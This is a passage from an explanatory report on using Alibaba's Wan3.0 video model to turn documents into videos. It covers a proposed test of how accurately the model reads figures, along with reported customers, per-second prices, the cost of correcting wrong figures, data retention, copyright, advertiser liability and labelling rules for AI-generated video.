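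*Preacher* also used Wan2.1 for comparison, in segments of five seconds.

Only the result from Huang and colleagues applies directly to Wan3.0, and it concerns drawing rather than reading. PaperTalker scored 84.2% on detail questions, which shows that a language model can carry many facts from a long document into a video. If Alibaba uses a language model to read files, Wan3.0 may be able to do something similar.

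But PaperTalker's task is easier. It works from the paper's source files, where every character is intact, while Wan3.0 may have to interpret a scanned PDF or a chart saved as a picture. PaperTalker is also designed to produce about ten slides with up to 50 words of narration each. That allows up to about 500 words, compared with about 75 in a 30-second film. Academic papers contain few price lists or sales tables.

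### A test that isolates reading

A researcher could test how well Wan3.0 reads slides by giving it a deck about an invented product. The deck might describe a kettle and give its capacity, power, boiling time, weight, price and warranty. The prompt would ask for a 30-second film with a large label for each of these six details, but would contain no figures.

The tester also makes a copy of the deck with six numbers changed. The capacity, for example, changes from 1.7 to 2.3 litres rather than to 1.1, because a 1.1 in a clip could also be a misdrawn 1.7. The tester then generates ten clips with the original deck, ten with the altered deck and ten without a file.

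Everything else stays the same, including the seeds, resolution, length and prompt rewriting setting. In *WanPE* (2026), using a language model to rewrite prompts in more detail raised preference scores for Wan3.0's video generator by 10.7 points on five-second clips and 18.8 points on 15-second clips.

Each set of ten clips should contain 60 labels. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

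| File | Original figure | Altered figure | Another figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deck | 39 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| None | 3 | 2 | 40 | 15 |
| Altered deck | 4 | 36 | 11 | 9 |

With the original deck, 39 labels match the file. But three of the same figures appear without any file, perhaps because many kettles hold 1.7 litres. Subtracting these lucky guesses, as Chen and colleagues do with prior knowledge, gives the share of labels that follow the file:

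Original deck: (39 − 3) ÷ 60 = 60%

Altered deck: (36 − 2) ÷ 60 ≈ 57%

In this example, Wan3.0 clearly uses the deck's contents, since the figures on screen change when the file changes. But too many of those figures are wrong for a company to publish the clips without checking them.

The 21 labels that don't match the original deck could be reading errors, drawing errors or omissions. To estimate how many are drawing errors, the tester can make ten more clips without a file but with all six figures in the prompt. If 48 of those 60 labels are correct, drawing errors probably explain about 12 of the 21 failures. The tester can also check the labels against the narration.

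The sixty labels amount to fewer than sixty independent trials because the same six figures appear in every clip. A larger test would use several decks and put figures in different places, such as body text, a table, a chart saved as a picture and the speaker notes. This would show which parts of a file Wan3.0 reads.

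## Business use: reported customers, intended uses, cost and obligations

No company appears to have published a test like that one. A business considering document input therefore has to rely on Alibaba's suggested uses, reports about customers and its own trial clips.

### Uses for documents and uses for the whole model

When public testing began, Alibaba suggested turning documents into teaching material, product demonstrations and business reports, according to Yicai. 凤凰网科技 also listed animated charts. Together with Alibaba's demonstrations, these suggestions cover four main uses: advertisements from product slides, lessons from training material, animated charts from spreadsheets and narrated summaries of reports.

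eWeek expected marketing, communications and training teams to benefit most, because they could start from an existing presentation instead of writing a script and creating visuals from scratch. That was a forecast on launch day, not a finding.

The four uses differ in how much harm a wrong figure can do and how easily someone would notice it. Advertisements are the safest to try first because they need only a few figures, which the marketing team that commissioned them probably knows by heart. Lessons are riskier because viewers don't yet know the right answer. For example, a new employee learning to dilute a cleaning fluid can't tell that 1:10 should have been 1:100. Charts put the most figures on screen at once, and Alibaba's own spreadsheet film got many of its figures wrong. A narrated summary can avoid on-screen text, but the narrator may drop a qualifying word such as "forecast".

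The uses reported for Wan3.0 as a whole are different. According to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, Alibaba said customers had used it since 6 August for short dramas and films, advertising and marketing, tourism promotion and music videos. 电脑商情在线 reported that the model had entered large-scale production in short drama, film and advertising. Simulated footage for self-driving cars and robots is a planned use.

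Only advertising appears on both lists, and an advertisement can just as well start from a written prompt and a few photographs. A screenwriter could upload a script as a Word file, but neither report mentions anyone doing so. So Wan3.0's popularity with film-makers is not evidence that businesses are using it to turn documents into videos.

### Named customers

凤凰网科技 reported that three companies had connected Wan3.0 to their services by the general release: Maiya, through its video platform 跳跃视界; the online retailer JD, through its Lingjing platform; and Meitu, which makes photo-editing apps. According to 电脑商情在线, four more platforms, Flova, Libtv, 巨日禄 and 海艺, were launching the model.

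凤凰网科技 doesn't describe what JD, Maiya or Meitu do with Wan3.0. A platform that uses the model can let people write prompts and upload pictures without letting them upload documents. JD would be the most interesting case, since an online retailer has product data for a huge range of goods and could turn each specification sheet into a short video.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that these three companies or any other named customer use document input, so there are no published customer results, such as hours saved, clips rejected or errors found.

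Companies may be using the feature without saying so publicly. It is only four months old, companies rarely explain how they made an advertisement, and many slide decks are confidential. But without customer reports, eWeek's expectation of less work remains untested. The most useful numbers a customer could publish are how many clips it generated for each one it used, and how long its staff spent checking them.

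### Prices

Alibaba Cloud charges per second of video. eWeek reported the standard dollar prices at the general release, EvoLink lists the official prices for the faster Prime version, and 凤凰网科技 reported the prices in mainland China.

| Resolution | Standard, per second | Prime, per second | Mainland China, per second | 30-second clip, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | $0.05 | $0.068 | 0.3 yuan | $1.50 |
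| 720p | $0.10 | $0.14 | 0.6 yuan | $3.00 |
| 1080p | $0.20 | $0.28 | 1.2 yuan | $6.00 |

At the exchange rate eWeek used in August, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the mainland prices are roughly a tenth lower than the standard dollar prices.

The Prime prices were probably still current in late November, because EvoLink listed them as official on a page with a Black Friday promotion. The standard prices date from the August launch, so a company should check Alibaba Cloud's current price list before setting a budget.

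Bills from the first month are a poor guide to later costs. TechNode reported a 30% discount on selected platforms from 24 August to 23 September, which brought 1080p video in mainland China down to 0.84 yuan per second. The full price is 43% higher.

EvoLink charges nothing extra for documents or webpages, so a 50-page report costs the same as a one-page product sheet. Reference video does raise the price. In EvoLink's example, a five-second Prime clip at 720p made with three seconds of reference video has an official price of $1.12, which is eight seconds at $0.14. Alibaba Cloud says sound doesn't affect the price.

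eWeek reported that Google's Veo 3.1 costs $0.40 per second in its standard tier, twice as much as Wan3.0 at 1080p. Assembled videos can cost far less than either. In the VideoAgent study, a whole video cost about $0.35.

### What it costs to correct one figure

Suppose the kettle manufacturer orders a 30-second advertisement at 1080p:

30 seconds × $0.20 = $6

The clip looks good, but the label reads "1.1 litres" instead of "1.7 litres". The manufacturer generates the clip again, and it takes four more attempts to get a usable one:

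5 clips × $6 = $30

With Prime, the same five clips would cost $42. Alibaba Cloud includes only successful tasks in its usage statistics, but it counts a task as successful when the service delivers a video, even if the capacity given in it is wrong.

Five clips may also not be enough. If one clip in five is free of errors, as in the earlier example about selected demonstrations, the manufacturer needs five clips on average. The chance that all of the first five contain an error is:

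0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

One manufacturer in three would therefore have spent $30 and still have no correct clip.

The obvious way to save money is to draft at 480p, where a 30-second clip costs $1.50, and pay for 1080p only once the draft is right. The saving depends on how many attempts the final version takes:

| Approach | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five clips at 1080p | 5 × $6 | $30.00 |
| Five drafts, then one clip at 1080p | 5 × $1.50 + $6 | $13.50 |
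| Five drafts, then three clips at 1080p | 5 × $1.50 + 3 × $6 | $25.50 |
| Five drafts, then four clips at 1080p | 5 × $1.50 + 4 × $6 | $31.50 |

The final 1080p clip may well take more than one attempt, because Wan3.0 generates it from new noise instead of enlarging the 480p draft. Even the same seed can't supply the same starting noise, since a widescreen picture has about five times as many pixels at 1080p as at 480p. The camera angle, the kettle's handle and the digits on the label can all differ from the draft.

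Rewording the prompt can change the clip even if the resolution and seed stay the same. If the prompt guides every step of generation in Wan3.0, as it does in Wan2.1, correcting one label can also change the kitchen behind it. Automatic prompt rewriting may change the clip further.

Drafts are useful for testing which facts the model selects, the order of the shots and the narration, but less so for lettering, because a small label that is unreadable at 480p might be readable at 1080p.

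A third approach is to repair only the faulty shot. Wan3.0 can edit an existing video, but it accepts at most 15 seconds of input, so the manufacturer has to cut the shot out of the 30-second clip first. If the standard version also charges for input video, editing a five-second shot costs:

(5 + 5) seconds × $0.20 = $2

That is a third of the price of a new clip, and the other 25 seconds stay unchanged. However, the model has to redraw the label and can get it wrong again. Covering the label in ordinary editing software incurs no generation fee and produces the right digits every time.

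For most companies, staff time will cost more than these fees. If an employee costs $40 an hour and takes ten minutes to compare a clip with the slides, each check costs $6.67, which is more than the fee for the clip.

### Where the document goes

A company with an unpublished price list has to find out where Alibaba processes the file, how long it keeps a copy and whether it trains models on the contents.

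Alibaba Cloud doesn't use the input or output of API calls to train or improve models, according to its *Service Agreements*, an overview page for Model Studio. The company also says in its FAQ that it encrypts the data customers transmit when they build applications.

Storage and computing can be in different places. Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (January 2026) explains that the region determines where the company stores prompts and outputs, while the deployment mode determines where the computing happens. Customers can't combine regions and modes freely. For the international mode, Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (April 2026) gives Singapore as the storage location, but the computing can take place anywhere except mainland China.

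Both pages are older than Wan3.0, so a European manufacturer that uses the Frankfurt address for the new model shouldn't assume that all processing stays in Germany. If its contracts or privacy rules require this, it needs written confirmation from Alibaba Cloud that covers Wan3.0 and uploaded documents.

The least clear point is how long Alibaba keeps the document. The things to delete include the uploaded file, any copy Alibaba's servers make when they fetch it, and the finished video.

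- The finished video has a clear limit, since Alibaba Cloud clears it automatically after 24 hours.
- The uploaded file may be in storage that the company controls, in which case the company can delete it as soon as the clip is ready. Model Studio also offers free temporary storage, with a web address that works for 48 hours, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Upload local files to get temporary URLs*. An expired address doesn't necessarily mean a deleted file.
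- For the copy made during processing, Alibaba Cloud's API reference gives no time limit.

Each file uploaded to Alibaba Cloud's temporary storage works with only one named model. The standard and Prime versions have separate model names, so a company that drafts with one and finishes with the other probably has to upload its slides twice.

Two broader assurances from Alibaba don't settle the matter. Alibaba says Qwen Cloud, the other platform for its AI models, holds inputs and outputs in memory only while it handles a request. That can't be literally true of Wan3.0's videos, which stay available for up to 24 hours, so the statement was probably written with text models in mind. Alibaba Cloud also says in its *Security Compliance FAQs* that customers control where their content is stored and for how long. This fits storage that a customer rents, but it is less clear what it means for a copy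 the customer never sees.

The free trial has different rules from the API. In its service-specific terms for Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud says it collects trial users' inputs and the model's outputs, and asks users not to enter personal information. An employee who tries the feature with a real customer presentation could therefore break their employer's privacy rules.

The terms also allow customers to use trial clips only to evaluate the model, not for any commercial purpose, and forbid passing them on to anyone else. If the manufacturer makes its best kettle film in the free trial, it can't publish that film and has to generate a new one through a paid service.

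A company that buys access through a reseller also has to read the reseller's terms, because its requests pass through the reseller before reaching Alibaba.

### Using someone else's webpage

Wan3.0 accepts any public webpage, but a company may need permission to reuse what's on it. Copyright generally protects a page's wording, photographs and drawings, but not its facts. The manufacturer could use a tourism site's figure for the height of the Eiffel Tower in a film about boiling water at altitude. Copying the site's text into the narration or closely imitating its photographs would be much riskier.

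A user who provides a link can't easily control what the model takes from the page, and the narrator might repeat a sentence word for word. Writing the needed facts in a separate document and uploading that instead removes most of the risk.

Alibaba gives similar advice in the usage policy for its consumer app, Qianwen, which also offers Wan3.0. It tells users to avoid entering existing works verbatim, such as literary works and song lyrics, and warns them against infringing other people's trade secrets and portrait rights. Entering a link to someone else's whole article is hard to reconcile with that advice, although the policy doesn't mention links and covers the app rather than the API.

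A video made from a competitor's product page might show the competitor's logo or design, even if every fact on the page is free to use. The policy gives putting a brand's logo on a T-shirt as an example of a request that could infringe someone's rights.

### Who answers for a wrong figure

If the published advertisement gives the kettle's capacity as 2.7 litres but it holds only 1.7, the customer will complain to the manufacturer, not to Alibaba. China's Advertising Law makes advertisers responsible for the truth of their advertisements, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers about a product's price or main characteristics. Neither law makes an exception for incorrect figures generated by an AI model.

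The manufacturer would also be unlikely to recover its losses from Alibaba if it had used a trial or one of Model Studio's application tools. Alibaba Cloud gives no warranty on content generated with these and makes the customer solely responsible for legal liability, disputes and losses. The customer must also compensate Alibaba Cloud for any losses that result.

That clause doesn't name the paid API, although the terms as a whole also cover Model Studio's model services. A company that plans to publish clips made through the API should check the main service agreement for the equivalent clause and, until it has done so, assume that it bears the risk.

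If an advertising agency makes the video, the contract should specify who checks the finished video against the source document. The agency may not know that 2.7 litres is wrong, and the manufacturer may assume that the agency has checked. Whoever approves the video should keep it together with the source document and the prompt.

### Labelling AI-generated video

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a label that viewers can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture and sound. People who post AI-generated content online must declare that it is AI-generated.

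A service may supply a video without the visible label at the user's request, but only after making clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling it. This may be why Wan3.0's API has a watermark setting. Alibaba Cloud leaves the watermark off by default, so a company that keeps the default must add a visible label itself before publishing the clip in China. Users of the free trial must leave any "AI-generated" label in place.

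Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of an AI system to mark generated video in a way that software can detect. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The article also requires a business that uses such a system to tell viewers when it publishes a deepfake.

Under the Act, a deepfake can show existing objects or places as well as people, provided that viewers would wrongly take the footage for real. A lifelike film of the manufacturer's actual kettle in a sunny kitchen could need a disclosure, but an animated bar chart almost certainly wouldn't. The disclosure can be more discreet in evidently creative or fictional works, though a product advertisement that passes for ordinary filming probably wouldn't qualify for that exception.

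One setting turns on the watermark. Alibaba Cloud's API reference doesn't describe the watermark's wording, size or position, or mention a hidden mark in the file. A company should therefore inspect a finished clip before relying on either mark, and again after editing, because some editing programs discard metadata when they export a video.
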